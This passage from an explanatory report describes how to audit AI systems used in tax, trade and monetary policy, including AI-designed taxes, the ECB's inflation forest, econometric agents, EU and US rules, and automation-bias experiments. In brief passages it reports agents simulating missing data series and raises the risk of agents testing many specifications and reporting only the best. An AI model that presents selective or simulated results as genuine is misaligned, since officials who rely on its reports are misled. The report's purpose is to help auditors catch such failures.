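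The learned taxes improved this trade-off by 16% compared with a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly earnings respond to tax. The planner set a higher top rate than the comparison policies and gave larger net subsidies to people on low incomes.

The 16% gain could mean 16% more output with the same equality, or 45% more equality with 20% less output, because the score multiplies the two (1.45 × 0.80 = 1.16). A finance minister would regard these as very different policies. The comparison may also overstate the planner's advantage, because Saez's formula is derived for one tax period at a time, while the simulated workers could plan across several.

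The workers avoided tax by shifting income between periods. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tax is 30% on the first 50 of income in each period and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 50 in each of two periods pays 15 + 15 = 30. A worker who earns 100 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 15 + 5 = 20. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay less. Zheng and colleagues report that the planner's taxes still performed well despite this tax avoidance.

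This is an advantage over a model in which people go on earning as before, because the simulation can expose a loophole before a government creates it. But it can expose only loopholes that its rules permit, and the simulated workers could not move abroad, set up companies or hire accountants.

The researchers also tested the taxes on people, who earned real money in a similar game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The learned policy achieved about the same trade-off between equality and productivity as the Saez formula, so its 16% advantage in the simulation did not carry over to human players on the measure used in training. It did better than the formula on another measure, which gives more weight to people with lower incomes. The result is still respectable, since the researchers had not recalibrated the policy for people. They call it a preliminary suggestion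 that the method could apply more widely, and they present it "without endorsing the particular tax schedules". A ministry that cited the paper to support a higher top rate would therefore be going beyond what the researchers claim.

### Making the policy readable

A neural network that sets tax rates is no easier to interpret than one that writes memos. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model instead and studies a different problem, the response to COVID-19 in the United States. Its simulation, fitted to real data, has 51 state-level governments (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.) that choose how strictly to close businesses and restrict activity, and a federal government that chooses how much to pay citizens directly. Each government's objective combines deaths and economic output.

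The team used log-linear policies. In a policy of this kind, each possible action gets a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the scores determine the probabilities:

log P(action) = b + w₁ × infections + w₂ × vaccinations + … − c

Here b and the w's are numbers learned in training, with separate values for each action, and c makes the probabilities add up to one. An official can read the weights directly. If the weight on infections is 0.7 higher for "close restaurants" than for "do nothing", a one-unit rise in infections doubles the odds of closing restaurants relative to doing nothing, because e^0.7 is about 2.

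The weights still need careful reading. Their size depends on units, so measuring vaccinations in per cent rather than as a fraction makes their weight a hundred times smaller. Weights are also hard to interpret when inputs move together. Trott and colleagues write in one place that the successful policies respond strongly to recovery and vaccination rates, and in another that they respond strongly to infection rates. Both can be true, but recoveries follow infections, and training can divide the weight between two such inputs in many ways that give nearly the same decisions. They also warn against over-interpreting explanations, particularly for complex models, because a plausible explanation may fail on new data.

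The log-linear policies were readable, and in the simulation they also achieved significantly higher social welfare than the comparison policies across a wide range of weights on health and the economy.

To test robustness, Trott and colleagues changed the simulation's parameters, such as by making infection rates higher or lower than the policy's designers had estimated. The gains survived a range of such errors. This is useful evidence that the policy can tolerate inaccurate parameters, but weaker evidence about mistakes in the simulation's structure. For example, the simulation assumes that larger federal payments make states more willing to accept unemployment in order to reduce deaths, and varying the infection rate doesn't test whether governors behave that way. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet guarantee robustness in general, and they describe their work as "descriptive,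 not normative".

### Auditing the objective function

The ranking of the two tariff offers depended on how much weight the ministry gave to farmers' losses. Both projects depend on a similar choice of weights, and an inspector can calculate the exact weight at which the advice changes.

In an invented case, a finance ministry's system compares two tax policies. Policy A gives equality of 0.60 and output of 100. Policy B gives equality of 0.75 and output of 82. If the system multiplies the two numbers, as the AI Economist did, A scores 60 and B scores 61.5, so it recommends B. Now let the score be

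score = equalityᵃ × output

where a is the weight on equality. Simple multiplication is the case a = 1.

| Weight a | Policy A | Policy B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 71.0 | A |
| 0.8 | 66.5 | 65.1 | A |
| 0.89 | 63.5 | 63.5 | Almost a tie |
| 1 | 60.0 | 61.5 | B |
| 1.5 | 46.5 | 53.3 | B |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.8 reverses the advice. The exact switching point is

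a* = ln(100/82) / ln(0.75/0.60) ≈ 0.89

An exponent means little to most ministers, but the inspector can explain it as a trade-off between equality and output. Moving from A to B raises equality by a quarter and lowers output by 18%. With a weight of 1, the formula favors B as long as the loss of output is under 20%. With a weight of 0.8, that limit falls to about 16%. The minister can then decide whether the gain in equality is worth losing 18% of output. If a report states only that "the model recommends B", she can't see that the recommendation depends on this judgment.

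How the formula combines the two goods matters as much as the weight. If the system added 100 × equality to output, A would score 160 and B 157, although a weight of 100 sounds as neutral as simple multiplication. Forecast errors can also change the result. If output under B turned out to be 80 instead of 82, the original formula would give a tie. An inspector who finds that a forecast error of 2.4% would reverse a recommendation should say so on the first page of her report.

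An auditor should take the formula for a model's objective from the code that ran, since descriptions of it can be wrong. Trott and colleagues write that a small discount factor, the number γ that makes later rewards count for less, emphasises long-term rewards. Under their formula, a small γ emphasises short-term rewards. This is probably a slip in the text, but it would matter a great deal if an official relied on it to choose γ. Each step in their simulation is one day, so a reward 100 days away counts for 37% of its value with γ = 0.99 and almost nothing with γ = 0.9.

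The inspector also has to look for what the formula omits. The AI Economist measures productivity by income, so unpaid care for a relative would add nothing to it. A formula that measures only income equality can also miss a rise in wealth inequality.

Testing another weight takes seconds for a system that only ranks two finished policies. A planner trained by reinforcement learning has to be retrained, because a different weight may lead it to a third, unexamined policy. Trott and colleagues needed one to two days for a training run, so testing forty settings one after another would take 40 to 80 days. Faster tools would make such an audit more practical, and *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) aims to cut the time needed for multi-agent macroeconomic modelling to seconds.

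### The ECB's inflation model

The European Central Bank's machine-learning model forecasts inflation, and people choose the policy. Of the systems in this section, the model is the closest to real decisions. Arce, Klieber and colleagues report in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (ECB blog, 21 April 2026) that it has been part of the toolkit for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022. It helps produce the short-term inflation forecast and assess the risks around it.

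The model is a quantile regression forest. It is made of decision trees, each of which sorts past periods by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether wage growth was above 4%, until each group contains periods with similar inflation. A forest has many trees, which differ because each one learns from a random part of the data. To make a forecast, the software runs the latest figures through every tree and notes which past periods end up in the same groups. A period that turns up often gets a large weight. The chance that inflation will be at or below some rate y is then

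P(inflation ≤ y) = total weight of the past periods in which inflation was ≤ y

The method produces a range of outcomes with probabilities and allows for sudden changes in behaviour. An earlier ECB article gives the example of firms that raise prices much faster after a large shock than after a small one, which a linear formula would miss.

The ECB's version uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. Economists compare the model's range with the official projection, which ECB and national central bank staff produce once a quarter. If the projection lies near or below the bottom of the range, they treat this as a sign that inflation could turn out higher than projected.

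In two quarters of 2025, the second and the fourth, the model's range for core inflation (which excludes energy and food) lay mostly or entirely above the official projections. Core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the projections both times. When the projection was closer to the middle of the model's range, it was also closer to the actual figure.

That record is encouraging but short, and some of the people reporting it helped develop the model. The range runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so it should contain about 68% of outcomes. Arce and colleagues report that it generally did. But even if the range is exactly right, the chance that it contains four outcomes out of four is only 0.68⁴, or 21%, while a range that is much too wide would contain all four nearly every time. An auditor would need several more years of forecasts to tell whether the range is too wide. The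 developers also tested the model on late 2022 to late 2024, which would help.

An audit should also check when each forecast was made. The model's forecasts for the first quarter of 2025 date from 17 October, 29 November and 28 January. The last was made after the quarter had begun and after the staff projection, so the fair comparison is between the projection and the model's forecast from the same week.

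A plain quantile regression forest also cannot forecast an inflation rate higher than any in its training data, because it only reweights past observations. This is a precise version of the Bank of Russia governor's objection that models can end up bound by the past.

### Explaining a forecast

The ECB post reports that wages and firms' expectations about their selling prices were the main forces behind the changes to the core inflation projections in 2025, but it does not name the method behind this statement. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (2026), a paper from the Czech National Bank, uses the same type of model and explains its forecasts with Shapley values, a common method for dividing a result among the inputs that contributed to it.

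A small example shows the calculation. With typical values for everything, the model forecasts inflation of 2.0%. If it receives only the latest wage figure, the forecast rises to 2.3%. With only the latest price expectations it is 2.2%, and with both it is 2.8%. Together the two inputs add 0.8 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value of wages is their average contribution over the two possible orders:

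½ × [(2.3 − 2.0) + (2.8 − 2.2)] = 0.45

For price expectations, the same calculation gives 0.35, and the two values add up to 0.8. With 60 variables there are far too many orders to try, so software usually uses shortcuts suited to the type of model.

These values explain the forecast, but like the forecast, they don't identify causes. Wages may get a large share of the forecast because they rise when demand is strong, and the strong demand may be pushing up prices. The inspector should check how officials describe these values in their briefings, because a mistake is more likely there than in the code.

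### Agents that do econometrics

Central-bank economists can also ask an agent to choose a statistical model, write the code, run it and report the result. Fluency is a particular hazard in this work. *AI Economist Agent* (Kato, 2026), which describes a scenario-analysis system unrelated to Salesforce's AI Economist, notes that fluent narratives alone do not establish the calculations an economic conclusion needs.

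*MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026), a BIS working paper published on 12 November 2026, proposes a way to constrain such an agent. MaRCo, the Macroeconometric Research Companion, gives an off-the-shelf coding agent plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications, and a tested reference library to read.

A bank that wants to know how a rate rise affects inflation can use a vector autoregression, a common tool that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. The analyst has to decide which variables to include, how many past quarters to use, and how to separate the effect of the rate from the reasons for changing it. An agent that improvises the last step could wrongly report that higher rates raise prices. With a dictionary of verified specifications, the agent can look up a standard choice, and an inspector can compare the agent's code with it.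 Because the workflow files are plain text, an official who can't program can read which steps the agent should have followed.

Verified components can still produce a flawed analysis, because the agent can pick a correct specification that doesn't suit the question or apply it to the wrong data. The agent may also fail to follow written instructions, so the audit log has to record which files it read, in which version, and which specification it ran. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for economic theory, adds checks at this point. It has a library of standard models with sixteen general entries, and two "gates". One checks whether a proposed model belongs to its stated family. The other requires a statement of what the model inherits, changes and adds, and a demonstration that its result doesn't already follow from the original model.

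Tests of econometric agents show why such checks should go beyond whether the code runs. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave language models 40 tasks. With two models, success rose from 79% when the model only wrote a script to 97% when it could also run and revise it. A second version of the abstract, which covers six models, gives 84% and 97%. The agents cost roughly three to five times as much to run. They removed most failures but only some of the wrong estimates, which, unlike crashes, give no sign that anything went wrong.

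*Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of one run. The agents assembled 17 data series, but only 13 were retrieved. The other four, including federal debt held by the public, were simulated. The system disclosed this and excluded the simulated series from the estimation. The main theoretical model had 16 equations for 17 unknowns, so the software did not solve it. No variable in the final regression corresponded to a variable in that model, but someone reading a polished summary could easily have assumed that the regression tested the theory.

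Error rates look worse at larger scale. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents evaluate policies from public data. An AI verifier checked 1,000 of the resulting papers and found errors in all of them, including at least one severe error in 842. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

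Agents also make it easy to try many specifications and report the best. If an agent tests 20 variables that have nothing to do with inflation, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The bank can guard against this by logging every specification the agent tries and withholding some data until the agent has made its final choice.

### Simulated households and committees

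Some researchers use language models as the workers and officials in a simulation. In TaxAgent, a 2025 system, a language model acts as the government and repeatedly adjusts tax rates as simulated households respond. Its developers report that it balanced equality and output better than the Saez formula or US federal income tax. Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair simulated the July 2025 meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, with agents modelled on its members. They also examined how political pressure might affect the members' votes, and found that it increased disagreement.

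A central bank could use such a meeting to collect objections before the real one. It would be poor evidence of how the members will vote, because one meeting yields one decision to compare with the simulation, and a language model that has read later news about a past meeting may simply repeat that news. In November 2026 Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, discussed using language models to analyse central-bank communication. According to Bentzien (2026), in *Lane*, he said the results need careful validation because they depend on the wording of the question and on the training data. The same applies to simulated meetings.

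A deeper problem, which economists call the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas, affects every model in this section. Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* explains it using the example of India's central bank. Suppose the bank begins to raise interest rates whenever food prices go up. Once firms and households expect this, they may change their prices and borrowing before the bank acts. A model trained on data from before the change can then give the wrong answer about the new policy.

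In a hypothetical economy, a 10% rise in food prices has in the past added one point to general inflation, because workers demanded higher wages to compensate. Under the new policy, workers expect the bank to bring inflation down, so they demand less and the effect falls to 0.4 points. A model that still predicts one point would lead the bank to raise rates too far, and testing the model on past data would not reveal the error, because it predicts that data very well.

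The two-level design of the AI Economist partly answers the Lucas critique, which Trott and colleagues mention as a weakness of purely empirical methods, because its simulated workers change their behaviour when taxes change. But they do so by maximising a reward that the researchers chose, after far more practice than any taxpayer gets. The design therefore replaces a doubtful assumption about the size of an effect with doubtful assumptions about what people want and how they learn. Language-model households have a similar weakness, since they respond as their training text suggests people would. Running either simulation more times cannot show that real households will do the same. That evidence has to come from outside the simulation, for example from a past tax reform that the model's developers did not use, or from introducing the policy in one region first.

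### A checklist in five steps

The order below is deliberate, because a careful sensitivity analysis of the wrong data is wasted effort.

1. Check the data. List every series with its source, its date and any later revision, and mark those that are proxies or simulated. When testing a forecast, use the figures that officials had on the day, since statistics offices often revise output and wages afterwards.

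2. Check the objective. Copy the formula from the code, calculate the score of each policy by hand, and find the weight at which the advice changes. Record who chose the weights and what the formula leaves out. For a pure forecasting model, ask which errors it treats as costly. A bank may mind an unexpected rise in inflation more than an unexpected fall.

3. Reproduce the result. Someone outside the team should run the stored code on the stored data and get the same numbers. A planner trained by reinforcement learning should train again from several random starting points, because two runs can end with different taxes. Language models can help with the routine part. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies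 in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A flag is a reason to look, and many may concern small differences. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

4. Test the sensitivity. Change the uncertain parameters one at a time and then together, and include at least one change in how people respond to the policy. If the advice reverses within the plausible range, the report to the minister should name the assumption responsible.

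5. Compare with a simple model. For inflation, one candidate is the forecast that next quarter will be the same as this one, and another is a straight-line formula with a few variables. For taxes, use the present schedule and an established formula. Choose the comparison before seeing the results, and test all the models on data that none of them has used. The Czech model did better than its linear benchmarks, which gives its central bank a reason to accept the extra complexity. If a model with 60 variables beats a one-line formula by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the bank should probably use the formula, which its staff can check on a single sheet of paper.

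## Legal duties, official review and sign-off

After an inspector has tested a planning system, an official still has to decide whether to act on its advice. The law mostly lets the ministry or central bank choose how to make that decision. Lawmakers wrote the main AI rules to protect people from automated decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and benefits, which differ from decisions about tariff offers or interest rates.

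### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The invented trade ministry's tariff agent meets this definition, and so would most machine-learning systems that forecast inflation. A public authority that uses such a system is a "deployer" and can have duties of its own.

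The duties that would most help an auditor apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, such a system must record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12). The provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26), a minimum that would be too short for a treaty dispute. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

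Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial summary, groups them into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Treaty negotiation and macroeconomic policy are not among them.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* confirms that the list of high-risk systems includes those meant to assist judicial authorities or to be used in alternative dispute resolution. A tool that helped arbitrators settle a trade dispute might therefore be high-risk, but an agent that prepares one government's opening offer would not be. A system meant to sway voters in a referendum on a treaty would also be on the list. In economic policy, a program that decides whether a family qualifies for a benefit is high-risk, but a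 model that recommends the national rate of that benefit is not.

Article 2(3) also excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A ministry that used one agent for both a defence pact and a fisheries agreement could not claim this exclusion for the fisheries work. It would seldom need the exclusion, because fisheries talks aren't on the high-risk list. The Commission negotiates tariffs for all EU member states. If it used an agent for this work, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be the competent authority under the Act.

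The high-risk duties will also start later than originally planned. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A high-risk system already in service by the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

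The amendments give strong powers to the AI Office, part of the Commission. It supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can order access and explanations, inspect premises, appoint outside auditors and make a company keep its documents. But it can use what it collects only to enforce the Act, and it generally has five years after an infringement to take action. A ministry that wants to know why its agent gave up the dairy limit can't expect the AI Office to find out, so it still needs a right of access in its contract with the vendor.

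Article 50 imposes a lighter duty that may apply to ordinary ministry work. Deployers must disclose that AI generated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that posts an unreviewed AI summary of a treaty would have to label it as AI-generated.

### American and British rules

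In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for civilian agencies' use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, and gave agencies a year to put them in place. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, access to services, or safety.

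Negotiation and monetary policy are again missing from the list, but it includes "strategic assets or resources", and the memorandum's examples of these include information marked as sensitive or classified. An agency could argue either way about whether a tool that handles a negotiating mandate falls under the list. It could also argue that the agent's memo is not a *principal* basis for an offer that a negotiator rewrites. The sign-off record would help settle the second point because it would show how often the negotiator changed anything.

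M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, which include systems protected by the procedures for classified foreign-policy information. The same agent could therefore fall outside the civilian rules once a department moves it to a classified network. A separate framework, issued with a national security memorandum in October 2024, prohibited some uses of AI in national security systems and required risk management for others. These rules change quickly (M-25-21 replaced a memorandum about a year old), so an auditor should confirm which text was in force on the day of the decision.

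The State Department's chat assistant is probably on the civilian side of this line. TMF describes the material it handles as often sensitive but unclassified. TMF also reports that the department wrote its own rules on how staff may use the tool and trained personnel at all levels. Those rules are likely to matter more than the OMB memorandum in most American diplomats' daily work.

Britain relies more on publication. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or deals directly with the public. The record describes what the tool does, who is responsible for it and how people oversee it. A tariff agent could qualify through its influence on decisions. But the exemptions broadly follow freedom-of-information law, which protects national security and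 international relations, so a department could leave out the agent's mandate and perhaps the whole record. The Bank of England is not a government department, so the requirement does not apply to its forecasting models in the same way.

### When a prompt becomes a public record

Records laws apply to these systems more reliably than AI laws do, because they cover information in any form. Under the US Federal Records Act, a prompt or an output can be a federal record if it documents an agency's decisions or activities. The agency must then keep it for the period set in its retention schedule. If a chat service deletes conversations after 30 days, the agency could breach the Act unintentionally.

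Public bodies don't have to publish every record they keep. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified foreign-policy information and, for 25 years, internal deliberations that qualify for a legal privilege. The British act exempts information that would harm international relations or the economy if released, but officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. EU institutions must refuse access if disclosure would undermine international relations or the Union's financial, monetary or economic policy.

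Requests for prompts have already succeeded. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT exchanges obtained under Britain's Freedom of Information Act from the department of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. They included a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. If a minister had asked how far to cut a dairy tariff, the department would have had a much stronger case for refusing the request, but it would still have had to find the exchange and justify withholding it.

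### How readily people follow the machine

Laws that require human oversight rely on the human noticing errors. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a national security setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

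Each participant practised five times with feedback and then judged ten aircraft under time pressure. After most of these judgements, a decision aid offered its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

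People with a moderate AI background (a mix of knowledge, familiarity and experience) were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore make some ministry staff more trusting of it, although the experiment measured existing background and did not test training.

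More skilled participants also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These rates combine good and bad advice, so they measure how often the AI influenced participants but not how often it misled them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every answer against a guide, the results were:

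| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for a ministry, because it leaves out the trials with good advice and adjusts for practice scores, AI background, age and other differences. By that estimate, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice.

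Military training is one possible reason for the difference, but the study can't separate it from two other explanations. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds correct, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance when there are two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

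The number of rounds casts doubt on the alarming figures for rejecting correct advice, and on Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. About 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's came with AI advice, and half of all rounds were easy. That gives about 520 easy rounds with advice for the cadets and 1,580 for the public. The totals in the table are almost the same, although the paper describes a comparison limited to cases where the AI contradicted the participant. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the two agreed from the start. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

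Rejecting a system's good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the aid had undergone "extensive testing and training" (8.5%) as when told it was still being tested (4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true. But a vendor's unsupported claim that its tariff agent is "fully tested" could have the same effect on officials, so the inspector should check such claims before they appear on the screen.

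Cadets identifying an aircraft in ten seconds are doing a very different task from officials reviewing a memo over two days. Evidence from other fields suggests that experts doing their own jobs are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their real ones. Many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result, and the bias was much weaker in the few that tested experts on realistic work. This is encouraging for ministries, but the survey covers few studies, and a diplomat with a heavy workload and a close deadline may behave more like a hurried online worker.

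The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an error when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. The ministry therefore encourages approval if officials can approve the agent's offer with one click but must write a two-page justification to reject it.

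### What humanitarian negotiators asked for

*ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) describes research with people who negotiate access to war zones for aid organisations and were already experimenting with ChatGPT. The negotiators preferred tools that helped them set out the context of a case and explore options and their risks. They had much less use for a system that recommended a strategy. They tolerated occasional false or biased output because they were used to checking information with colleagues.

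That tolerance is reasonable only if the checking happens, and it is the view of people interested enough to take part. For an earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), 35 people from networks that included the Red Cross and the United Nations answered a recruitment survey, and 13 agreed to an interview. Negotiators who distrust AI may not have replied.

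A trade ministry could follow the same preference by having its agent present three offers with their drawbacks instead of one recommendation. The official would then have to choose one, which is harder to do without reading them. The order of the offers could still influence the choice, so the software should randomize it.

### A sign-off procedure in five steps

The procedure below is for consequential decisions, such as an opening offer or a change to an inflation projection. It would be far too slow to use for every routine cable. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, and some parts have more support than others.

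| Step | What the official records | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge first | A provisional decision, the main reason and a confidence score from 1 to 7 | Experiments with members of the public |
| 2. Read the advice | The system's main grounds, in the official's own words | Researchers use a similar check on attention; its effect on decisions is unproven |
| 3. Check sources | Which figures, against which documents, with what result | Arithmetic, but no trial as part of a sign-off |
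| 4. Give reasons | Why the final decision agrees with the advice or differs from it | Indirect, from one medical study |
| 5. Name who answers | One person and one office | A principle of public administration |

Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. The trade ministry's analyst might write "dairy tariff of 6%, because border farms cannot absorb more, confidence 5" before the software shows her the agent's recommendation of 4%. Researchers use this order to measure reliance on AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants made a prediction, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, saw the AI's advice and then decided.

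Deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion may also improve the decision. In a 2021 experiment about meals, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including deciding first. As a group, these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less, so a ministry should expect complaints and workarounds.

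The confidence score is also somewhat useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis covered only 206 disagreements with the AI, from 27 participants, and the researchers chose it after the experiment. Confidence can also lead people to keep a wrong answer. If the analyst scores her confidence at 2 and then accepts the agent's figure, someone should check the sources more carefully than usual.

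*More Isn't Always Better* also asked participants to select the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted, to make sure they had read it. An official can check her own reading in a similar way by writing one or two sentences on why the agent proposed 4%, and she isn't ready to approve the proposal if she can't.

*Check sources.* Suppose the memo contains 60 figures, of which 3 are wrong. If the analyst checks n of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is

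1 − [C(57, n) / C(60, n)]

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from a. Checking 10 figures gives her a 43% chance, 20 gives 71% and 30 gives 88%. A small random sample is therefore a weak safeguard against a few errors. She should check every figure that could change the offer, such as the import forecast and the present tariff, and sample the rest. The software should choose the random part, because people tend to check what is easiest to find.

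Officials should give reasons on the form, with the same amount of explanation whether they agree or disagree, so that agreeing isn't quicker. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Researchers can score diabetes predictions against correct answers, so the benefit may be smaller for a tariff offer.

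*A named person should answer for each part of the work.* Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who built his own AI assistant, told The Korea Herald: "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." In the tariff case, the analyst answers for her checks and the lead negotiator for the offer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, which gives some reason to think that requiring a named signature changes behaviour. The requirement could also make officials too cautious to depart from the agent's advice, because an official who wrongly overrules it takes the blame alone, while the blame for following bad advice is shared. Managers can reduce that fear by reviewing officials' reasons as well as their results.

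### How rubber-stamping appears in the records

An inspector can examine the five entries as well as the signature. A high rate of agreement with the agent proves little by itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that simple measures of reliance can't separate people who follow the AI from people who already held the same view. The inspector should therefore start with cases where the official's first judgement differed from the agent's advice.

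The table compares two invented officials who each signed 200 memos. The ministry also gave each of them 20 realistic test files containing planted errors.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement already matched the advice | 120 | 120 |
| First judgement differed | 80 | 80 |
| Changed to the agent's answer | 76 | 44 |
| Final decision matched the advice | 98% | 82% |
| Opened at least one source | 9 memos | 171 memos |
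| Median time from opening the advice to signing | 2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Caught the planted error | 3 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Official A gave up her own view in 95% of disagreements and almost never opened a source. The agent might have been right nearly every time, so the first six rows don't show that she was wrong to defer. The planted errors are better evidence because the inspector knows the correct answer.

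*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) provides categories for scoring such files. An official over-relies on the AI when she starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes her mind. She relies too much on herself when she starts with the wrong answer, receives correct advice and doesn't change her mind. The inspector should include files with correct advice too, or an official could get a perfect score by rejecting all advice. The test files must stay separate from real correspondence so that a planted error can't end up in a letter to another government.

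Other signs are easier to find, such as identical reasons across dozens of memos, which suggest copying. If the log records that the official opened the advice before saving her "first" judgement, that judgement is not evidence that she reached it independently. The software can withhold the advice until it has stored her judgement, although a colleague could still email her the memo.

Once officials know which signs the inspector looks for, they can fake them. Someone can open a source and leave it on the screen for twenty minutes, or change every tenth offer by half a percentage point. Planted errors are a harder test to cheat on because the official has to find them. A specialist who has worked on the same product for ten years may also have good reason to approve quickly. The inspector should talk to the official before reporting a problem and ask about workload, because if everyone in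 the office signs within two minutes, the likely cause is the number of memos.

### Who answers for a central bank

In a central bank, the people who sign off on a decision may be several steps away from the AI. A model forecasts inflation, an economist puts the forecast in a briefing, the chief economist presents it, and a committee votes on the interest rate. The committee is clearly responsible for the rate, but its members may be unable to explain the part of their reasoning that came from the model.

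Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that accountability must begin before the committee votes. She distinguishes using an algorithm to classify data from using it to produce forecasts, scenarios or recommendations, which can influence what a committee considers relevant. When AI plays a material part, she wants the bank to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it.

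She thinks the European Central Bank's (ECB's) independence makes this more pressing. The ECB takes no instructions from governments, and in return it has to explain its decisions, primarily to the European Parliament. A committee member who can say only that "the model indicated upside risks" hasn't given an explanation that a parliamentarian can challenge.

Mustacchi warns of what could happen but offers no case in which a bank failed to reconstruct a decision. Committees have always relied on models that few of their members could rebuild, and the older models raised the same question about responsibility. But an official could trace a forecast from a short formula by hand, which is much harder with a forest of decision trees and sixty variables.

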